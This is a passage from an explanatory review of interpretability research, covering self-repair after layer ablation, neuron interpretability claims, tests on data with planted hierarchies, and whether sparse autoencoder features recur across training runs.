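An attention layer that contributes more after an ablation is acting as a backup. A feed-forward network that subtracts less may just be operating as usual, since it has less to subtract from, rather than compensating for the missing layer.

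Researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. But they studied one model on one type of task and ablated whole layers. They also measured only the answer's score, so the later layers may have restored the score of "baseball" without restoring the features the missing layer would have provided.

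Self-repair complicates the test of whether "husky" depends on "dog". If removing "dog" at layer 6 barely weakens "husky" at layer 9, layers 7 and 8 may have restored the missing information. Repeating the removal with those layers held at their original values would show the direct connection, and the difference between the two results would show how much they compensate. Direct effects alone can also mislead, because McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect but a large total effect.

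### Corrections in an ordinary run

Later layers also undo some of what earlier layers add when nobody has intervened in the network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each pair of layers adds to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to add vectors that partly opposed each other. The average cosine was about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. If two additions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first.

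That is a lot for vectors with 4,096 entries, as in Llama 3.1 8B, because the cosine between two random vectors of that size is typically within about 0.016 of zero. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and did not appear between layers further apart. This fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly cancel what is already in the stream.

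To check that the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of the first layer's addition. When they doubled it, the second layer's addition opposed it more. When they removed it, the second layer's addition often pointed in the same direction as the missing one instead. So the same pair of layers can show both correction and something like self-repair.

The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes along different directions. Along some of the main directions in what the previous layer had added, the response was close to −1, so the layer removed nearly all of that layer's contribution. Along others, the response was about 0.5, so the layer strengthened the contribution by about half.

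They suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones after attention has gathered more context. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They didn't test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with corrections being more common at numbers and punctuation, which depend heavily on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had 12.4 corrections on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

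If they are right, a feature that a researcher finds at layer 14 may be gone by layer 15 and play no part in the answer. A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer can't show whether a feature lasts, but a cross-layer transcoder can in principle, because a single transcoder feature can write "thousand" at one layer and remove it at the next.

The result also limits what earlier layer-swapping experiments show. Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring layers often did little harm in GPT-2 and Pythia, but GPT-2 is one of the two families without these corrections. Layer order may matter more in Llama or Gemma, where each layer partly corrects the one before.

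### Cammarata's case for native neurons

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders are only necessary if a network's own neurons are too mixed to use. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make the case that they are, but withdrew it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as an informal working hypothesis, he argues that he and Olah misread their evidence for superposition.

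Cammarata first argues that if the network had stored "car" across a set of dog neurons, later neurons should have weights that pick out that combination and recover the car. He reports that none do. He also says that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

The interpretation of the neuron for cats and cars is more disputed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape shared by both. In 2020, he and his co-authors considered and rejected the idea that it responds to a shared feature. Images they had optimised to excite the neuron contained eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the V-shape explanation would also have to account for the cat legs. A simple way to settle this would be to test the neuron on plain V shapes, and on cats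 and cars with the V removed.

Cammarata's second argument comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He added architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. After retraining, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, and the rest of the network broadly interpretable too.

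He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. One responded to many kinds of car, where larger networks had several neurons for specific cars. Superposition predicts instead that a network with fewer neurons will pack more unrelated features into each. The result is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't have to produce arbitrary mixtures, at least in an image classifier.

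"Car" appears as one neuron in a small network and as several in a large one, much as features split when a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows. A researcher looking for a category tree could therefore find a different level of it in each network, even if both were trained on the same photographs.

The retrained network has a different architecture, so it can't show that the original was clean. To examine the original, Cammarata retrained the old design and followed the least legible neurons as they developed. He reports that they began to detect neighbouring concepts, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. In one example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected two unrelated things.

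This kind of explanation could become too easy to find, since almost any two concepts can be linked through a few intermediate ones. But it can be tested against the order in which the responses appear. If "do it yourself" had appeared before "diy", the neuron couldn't have grown in the way he describes.

### Labels for neurons in language models

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron there can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". These are his estimates:

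| Result of the audit | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2% to 4% |

Counting by pole may give a higher figure than counting by neuron, because a neuron that is positive for one concept and negative for an unrelated one would count as two clean poles. The result also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says not to put much weight on the precise figure.

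Earlier results were very different. He cites a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, in which about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Better tools, newer models and a looser idea of "one job" could each explain part of the difference, and the audit doesn't separate their effects.

The same news report, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, includes two critical replies. Christopher Potts, of Stanford University, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. He also thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

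Hilton's figure and Cammarata's don't necessarily conflict, because labeling a neuron doesn't explain how the network uses it. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons would need 10,000 labels but have 9 million connections between adjacent layers. A researcher can't tell from the label "wheel" which of those connections make a car detector. Potts's objection applied well to the essay's preliminary audit, but he replied before Goodfire published a more systematic study.

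In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they have several distinct roles.

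They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model distinguished text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from ablating the neuron as the best possible simulation could have.

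Judging neurons by their output can also show that some apparent mixtures of concepts are a single concept. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

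### How many neurons a circuit needs

A circuit with too many neurons would be impossible to follow, even if each neuron could be interpreted. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass and found that the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a small share of these neurons at any one time.

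inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how this changes with size. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has so many more neurons that the number it needed rose about twentyfold:

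| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The same study found that expert neurons look clean partly because of how a model sorts tokens among its experts. If an expert receives only tokens from computer code, its neurons will look specialised in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. inneratom-ai hadn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied.

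A circuit of 286,000 neurons is too large for anyone to read, but it preserves nearly everything the model does with a token, including its grammar and the style of the text. A circuit for a single behaviour can be much smaller. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through neurons and found that neurons gave as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders did.

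Neuron circuits also avoid a source of unreliability in transcoders, which are separate trained networks whose features could change if retrained. The neurons are part of the model itself, so they stay the same whoever examines it, although their labels and the rule for pruning the circuit can still vary.

A network's neurons may not be a complete list of its features, even in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found that its curve detectors come in families that together cover every orientation, but *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps among the neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. Tracing only neurons would have missed these additional detectors. Applying the same method to Cammarata's retrained networks would show whether the updated architecture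 closes the gaps.

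## Tests on data with a known hierarchy

Nobody has a list of the features that Llama or InceptionV1 uses, so when two methods disagree about one of these networks, researchers can't look up which is right. If they build the hierarchy themselves, they can check whether a method finds it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four types of SAE on artificial activations. Each activation has 100 entries and combines a few directions from a known set of 3,200. Three of the types, including a Matryoshka SAE, accounted for 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted directions. The fourth recovered nearly all of them in one setting. On a real model, a researcher would have had the reconstruction scores but no list of true directions to compare the features with.

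Other researchers have built artificial activations from a tree of features, in which a child feature is active only when its parent is. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), standard SAEs absorbed the parent features in these tests, and Matryoshka SAEs absorbed them less. The parent features were active in the data, so the absorption came from the SAE.

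A more demanding approach is to build the hierarchy into the data used to train a network. This tests the network and the probe together. If the probe doesn't find the hierarchy, either the probe missed it or the network solved the task in some other way.

### Animals and plants before canaries and salmon

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how a very simple network learns a category tree. The network receives an item, such as "canary", and has to predict its properties. It has two layers of weights and is linear, so it only multiplies and adds. Their example has four items and five properties. The version here adds "grows" and "has roots" to make the tree symmetrical:

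| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The distinction between animals and plants corresponds to the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) across the four items. Multiplying each row of the table by this pattern entry by entry and summing gives 0, 2, −2, 1, 1, −1 and −1. That list has length √12 and the pattern has length 2, so the pattern's singular value, the factor by which the table stretches it, is √12/2 = √3, or about 1.73. The pattern for canary against salmon, (1, −1, 0, 0), has a singular value of only 1, because those two differ just in flying and swimming.

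Let s be a pattern's singular value and a the strength with which the network has learned it so far. Training moves a towards s at a rate that depends on the number of layers:

two layers: da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

one layer: da/dt = (s − a)/τ

Here τ sets the overall speed of learning. In the two-layer network, a is the product of a weight in each layer, and each weight grows in proportion to the other. Learning therefore starts slowly and then speeds up, and it speeds up sooner when s is large. The time to get from a tiny starting value ε to within ε of s is (τ/s) ln(s/ε) with two layers and τ ln(s/ε) with one. With ε = 0.001, the times are:

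| Pattern | Singular value | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0τ | 7.9τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3τ | 7.5τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |

The two-layer network learns the broad distinction well before the narrow ones, while the one-layer network learns them all at about the same time. When the two-layer network can separate animals from plants but not canaries from salmon, it predicts the average of the two animals, and so mistakenly gives salmon a score of 0.5 for flying until it learns the narrower distinction. Saxe and colleagues prove that a one-layer network never goes through such a phase.

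The derivation assumes small starting weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs. The singular values, rather than the tree itself, determine the order of learning, so if categories in the middle of the tree differ sharply enough from one another, the network learns those first.

"Broad before narrow" here describes the order of learning during training, not the order of layers. The network's single hidden layer ends up representing all the distinctions at once, so the levels of its category tree are not spread across successive layers.

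Transformers can learn nested categories in the same order. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) follows a transformer trained on an artificial grammar whose words belong to categories at three levels. In copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps, the word vectors first split into the broadest categories, with no visible subgroups yet.

### The random hierarchy model

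Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, planted a different kind of hierarchy, in which wholes consist of parts. Their random hierarchy model generates each training example as follows:

1. Pick one of n classes, such as "husky".
2. Replace it with one of m possible strings of s parts, such as "head, body".
3. Replace each part with one of m strings of s smaller parts. "Head" might become "pointed ears, pale mask" or "pointed ears, blue eyes".
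4. Continue until there have been L rounds of replacement. The network sees only the final string and the class.

The rules are chosen at random in advance, and no two parents can produce the same string. Each parent can produce m strings, and swapping one for another never changes the class.

With 8 classes, 8 variants, 2 parts and 3 rounds, each example has 2³ = 8 entries, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible examples. The number that a deep network needs for training is far smaller:

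P* ≈ n · mᴸ = 8 × 8³ = 4,096

Cagnetta and colleagues found that this formula matched the results of convolutional networks of different depths on tasks of different sizes. Two-layer networks needed a substantial fraction of all possible examples.

The formula comes from a counting argument. Interchangeable strings occur equally often in each class, so a learner can find them by comparing how often each string occurs in huskies, beagles and so on. Let v be the number of different symbols at each level. The relative differences in frequency between classes are about √(mv/mᴸ), and the random error in measuring them from P examples is about √(nmv/P). The differences become detectable when the error falls to the same size, at P = n · mᴸ.

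To see whether the networks used this shortcut, the researchers swapped interchangeable strings in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed:

sensitivity = average squared change after a swap / average squared difference between two random inputs

A sensitivity of 0 means the layer no longer distinguishes the variants. In a four-layer network trained on a three-level task, the sensitivities for all three levels fell together as the training set approached P*. Layer 2 and later layers stopped distinguishing the smallest variants, layer 3 and later layers stopped distinguishing those one level up, and layer 4 stopped distinguishing the highest. The first layer can't, in general, learn to ignore these differences, because grouping arbitrary variants takes more than one linear step.

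This depth order matches the planted hierarchy level by level. It is also good evidence of composition, since each layer discards exactly the detail that the next level doesn't need. But a network with four layers for three levels could hardly arrange them any other way, whereas a 40-layer network could spread each level over many layers or handle several levels in one.

Cagnetta and colleagues also chose rules that kept the hierarchy but made each part equally common in every class. The same kind of network then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible examples. A network can evidently fail to learn a perfect hierarchy in its data if no simple statistic reveals it.

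In the original model, every example has a tree of the same shape, which is unrealistic. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, let each symbol expand into either two or three others. The network then has to infer which tokens belong together, and some strings have several possible parents. A similar counting argument still predicted how many examples convolutional networks and transformers needed. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that, for the original model, each layer of a deep convolutional network can learn a stand-in for the rules of its level from inputs and classes alone.

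### Reading a parse tree from a transformer

Those networks were trained only to predict the class at the top of the tree. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small to predict the next token, then looked for the whole tree in their representations.

The main grammars have seven levels, with the root at level 1 and the tokens at level 7. Every level below the root has three symbols, and each symbol expands into two or three symbols from the next level. The model receives the resulting strings without their trees. A string can have hundreds of tokens but uses only three different ones, so a short stretch usually fits many parts of the grammar. Even someone who knows the rules would need paper and perhaps half an hour to check one string.

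For each token, a probe on the last layer had to name the symbol above it at every level, much as one might ask which phrase and which clause a word belongs to. The probe was linear in the activations but could combine positions from the entire string, because the first word of a phrase may not reveal what kind of phrase it is. These are the accuracies for the standard GPT design on the hardest grammar:

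| Level of the tree | Untrained network | After 2,500 steps | After 50,000 steps | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the tokens) | 71.3% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 84.2% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| 4 | 44.6% | 57.2% | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 59.9% | 84.4% | 88.4% |
| 2 (just below the root) | 68.6% | 68.7% | 80.5% | 85.9% |

Training accounts for only 17 points of the 85.9% accuracy at level 2, compared with 50 points at level 4. A version that uses the distance between tokens in its attention reached 93.5% at level 2. DeBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden tokens, reached only 77.5%, perhaps because it can usually fill a gap from nearby tokens without working out the top of the tree.

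All levels of the tree are present by the last layer. When Allen-Zhu and Li probed all 12 layers, the levels nearest the root became readable only in the deeper layers. As in the random hierarchy model, small parts become readable in earlier layers than the larger wholes. But Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so these experiments can't show whether the levels would appear at the same layers with another seed.

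They also argue that the transformer parses with something like dynamic programming, the textbook method for such grammars. This method builds a table of which stretches of text can form which symbols. If "A" can expand into "B C", and the table has a B followed directly by a C, the two together can form an A. A transformer could do this by storing each symbol at the last token of its stretch and having later tokens attend to that token. Probes did find the symbols at or next to those tokens, and attention tended to run from the end of one stretch to the end of the one before.

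This fits the explanation well, but one of the paper's comparisons weakens the case for it. In one variant, every attention head took a fixed average over preceding tokens, so it couldn't attend selectively to the ends of stretches. The probe still read level 2 from this network with 93.5% accuracy, better than from the standard GPT. So a probe can read the tree even without the attention pattern that is supposed to build it.

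### Why the two orders of learning differ

In the table above, the transformer learned the small parts first and the top of the tree last, while the networks of Saxe and colleagues learned the broadest distinctions first and the finest last. This difference makes sense because the two trees represent different things. Saxe and colleagues used a tree of categories, and a network can tell animals from plants without being able to tell a canary from a salmon. It learns the broad distinction first because more of the properties depend on it. The transformer's tree shows how small parts combine into larger ones, and a network can't recognise a clause before it can recognise the phrases that make it up.

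Findings of "broad before narrow" in one network and "small before large" in another are therefore compatible. The same network might do both, for instance by learning "noun" before "animal noun" and phrases before clauses.

The bottom-up order may not be strict either. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) mentions a 2025 study in which transformers learned several subgrammars in parallel, each covering part of a string. In the random hierarchy model, networks needed the same number of training examples to learn every level, although that experiment varied the size of the training set, not the number of training steps.

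### Subgoals in the middle layers

A hierarchy can also extend over time. Someone who walks to the shop and then to the post office takes hundreds of steps but has only two subgoals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict single steps also represents the subgoals behind them.

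In one environment, an agent moved around a grid of 49 squares and had to visit coloured squares in a certain order. Each of the four subgoals was a pair of colours. A six-layer transformer learned to predict the agent's next move from recordings without subgoal labels. A linear probe then predicted the current subgoal from the activation at each step. Averaged over ten seeds, the probe's accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with 25% for guessing.

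An accuracy of 50% is better than it sounds because the agent's first few moves often fit several subgoals. The probe became more confident in the correct subgoal as the agent continued. The main text describes the probes as remaining strong up to the final layer, but an appendix reports that they got worse near the output in models trained for longer.

To test whether the model could also be steered, Kobayashi and colleagues froze it and trained a matrix U for each subgoal, which changed the activation h at one layer:

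h′ = h + Uh

Switching between these matrices in the right order led the model to complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders it had never seen. The same method worked on a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a different type of sequence model. In both environments, steering succeeded most often near the middle layer, although the subgoal remained readable well beyond it. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the model needs the remaining layers to turn a subgoal into individual moves. In Jiang's bracket-counting models, the layer where a probe worked best also differed from the layer where an intervention had the most effect.

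The matrices required subgoal labels, so the researchers also trained a second network to steer the frozen model without them. This network had to choose an intervention and decide when to switch to another. Across a range of settings, it switched almost exactly when the subgoal changed. When the researchers trained both networks together instead, the second one usually switched only once, at the start. This suggests that the subgoals were already in the frozen model and weren't just a product of the second network.

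Individual interventions had a smaller effect. Researchers took codes that the second network had used on the way to a given colour and inserted them in new situations. For the robot, this raised the rate of reaching the chosen colour from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never occurred in that order in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar evidence from a much larger model, GPT-OSS-20B. A probe on the model's activations predicted its next move in a navigation task 66.49% of the time. The best probe predicted all of the next seven moves correctly only 3.8% of the time, but guessing would do so about 0.006% of the time. The activations therefore contain a rough plan for several moves ahead, though this doesn't show that the model divides its route into subgoals.

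### From planted to natural data

Tests on planted data are better for ruling a method out than for approving it. If an SAE can't find 3,200 directions known to be present, the features it identifies in Llama need other supporting evidence. Success shows only that a method works on data designed to be clean. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, chose grammars with strict levels to make the match between the tree and the activations as clear as possible.

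Ordinary text and photographs are hard to use for these tests because they don't come with one correct tree. Linguists can draw different trees for the same sentence, and a probe's success with one of them doesn't rule out the others. Natural data aren't necessarily harder to learn, though. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from real English sentences, which are short and have little local ambiguity.

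The theories also make predictions about natural data. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They had to guess the number of levels (three) and the number of variants per part (5 to 15), and they estimated that a network would need about 1,000 to 30,000 examples. This is comparable to what modern networks need, but the range is so wide that it would probably have included the real number even if the formula were wrong.

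The order in which networks learn the levels is a better test. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) examines models that generate text or images by gradually removing noise. With more training, their text became coherent over longer distances, as expected if models learn small parts before large ones. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that models trained to predict the next word learn broad distinctions, such as verbs versus other words, faster than narrow ones, such as tense. Both orders therefore appear outside the artificial tasks used to predict them. Neither result concerns where the network represents each level, so the evidence for one level per layer still comes only from data with a planted hierarchy.

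## Whether a second run finds the same features

Researchers have no list of the true features of a real network such as Llama to check an SAE's features against, but they can train the SAE again and see whether it finds the same ones. If a "husky" feature appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to call it a feature of the network, and any tree or circuit that contains it is doubtful too.

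The usual test goes like this:

1. Save a network's activations at one layer.
2. Train two SAEs on them, with the same data and settings but different random starting weights.
3. Pair up the features of the two SAEs by the cosine between their directions. Their order in the dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,041 in the other.
4. Count the pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7.

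A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. But it allows an angle of 46 degrees, so two matched features can differ quite a lot.

The count can also miss real agreement. Suppose the activations have three dimensions and the two runs find these features:

first run: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

second run: (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

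The second set also consists of three perpendicular vectors of length 1, so a weighted sum of either set can produce any point in the space. The cosine between an axis and a vector from the second run is one of that vector's entries. The largest entry is 2/3 (0.67), so at a threshold of 0.7 the two runs have no features in common.

Sparsity is supposed to prevent this. If every activation lies along one of the axes, the first set needs one feature for each activation and the second needs all three, so training should favour the first. But if the activations spread evenly in all directions, neither set is sparser, and the random starting weights may decide which one the SAE learns.

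### The first large comparison

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of the test. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, used to detect it, and a decoder direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose found the best one-to-one pairing of features across runs twice, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

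Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the output of one feed-forward network in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. A blog post from EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, gives 53% for what looks like the same Pythia comparison, so the exact number may depend on training details.

The share of features without a match fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each input, overlapped less between runs than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total strength of the features.

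Very small dictionaries can be much more repeatable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match across five runs of an SAE with 15 features.

A feature can have a clear label and still not recur in a second run. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description could tell when the feature was active with 86.5% accuracy. The feature's assigned partner in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10.

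Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, given suitable design choices. But this score is an average similarity, so it isn't comparable with a percentage of matches. If half the pairs had a cosine similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% would pass the threshold.

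### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With two runs, a researcher can't tell whether an unmatched feature is rare or just unlucky. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

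reappearance rate = runs with a match / 95

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. The paper calls a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% fell between the two cut-offs, although the paper says that relatively few features lie in the middle. Given the overall average, features in this middle group must reappear in roughly 60% of runs on average, so the division into two groups isn't very clean.

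Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They did this to make the comparison fairer, because unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

Stable and unstable features also responded to different things. Unstable features were typically described as responding to word fragments, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable ones included features for the phrase "so as to" and for words related to peace. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

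These are some of the results for different types of SAE on the same layer:

| SAE type | Active features per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

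The most repeatable SAE reconstructs the activations worst, so there is some trade-off. It isn't a strict one, because JumpReLU explains as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80 active features and has only a third as many unstable features. (HierarchicalTopK has nothing to do with categories. It trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features.)

Repeatability also changes with depth. In runs covering several layers of GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10. Gemma 2 2B showed the same trend, but Pythia-160M didn't always. This makes it harder to use SAEs to find the layer where a feature first appears, because a run may miss a feature that is present in an early layer.

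Paulo and Belrose say that Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection. They suspect that earlier success in matching Gemma features across neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed.

One remedy is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. The resulting dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Some features drifted towards less repeatable directions during the extra training, which suggests those directions are useful for reconstruction and not just noise.

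### Unstable features in a shared region

The three-dimensional example suggests how features can fail to recur even when both runs find the same thing. To look for this, Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the unstable features as a group, which is roughly the number of dimensions they fill. The unstable features filled 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features.

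The main directions of the unstable features in one run accounted well for the unstable features in another, although hardly any individual feature had a match. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about as well in others.

Some of this overlap would occur by chance. Unstable features fill about 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random 450-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would capture about 59% of the variance of any set of vectors. The fit is also good with fewer dimensions, which is better evidence because chance would then capture much less of the variance.

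Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space to test whether a shared region could cause the instability. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, while the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to make them unstable. The researchers don't claim that crowding explains every unstable feature in a real model.

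In a category tree, two runs might find the same broad region but subdivide it differently. For example, both could reserve the same few dimensions for dogs but divide that region into different breeds. A researcher who compared only individual features would wrongly conclude that the runs represented dogs entirely differently.

### More data and smaller weights

If an SAE simply hasn't seen enough examples, more data should make its features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature:

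| Model and SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

(BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number for each input.)

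Agreement between runs rose with data in every row. The SAEs needed far less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn the same features in separate runs. On Gemma, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million, with a gap of less than one percentage point.

These percentages come from comparing different amounts of data, not different seeds, and may be higher than a new seed would give. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs, and in two of them the matched features have the same position number in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 positions, this would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same weights.

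Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, using fresh seeds. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at around 8%.

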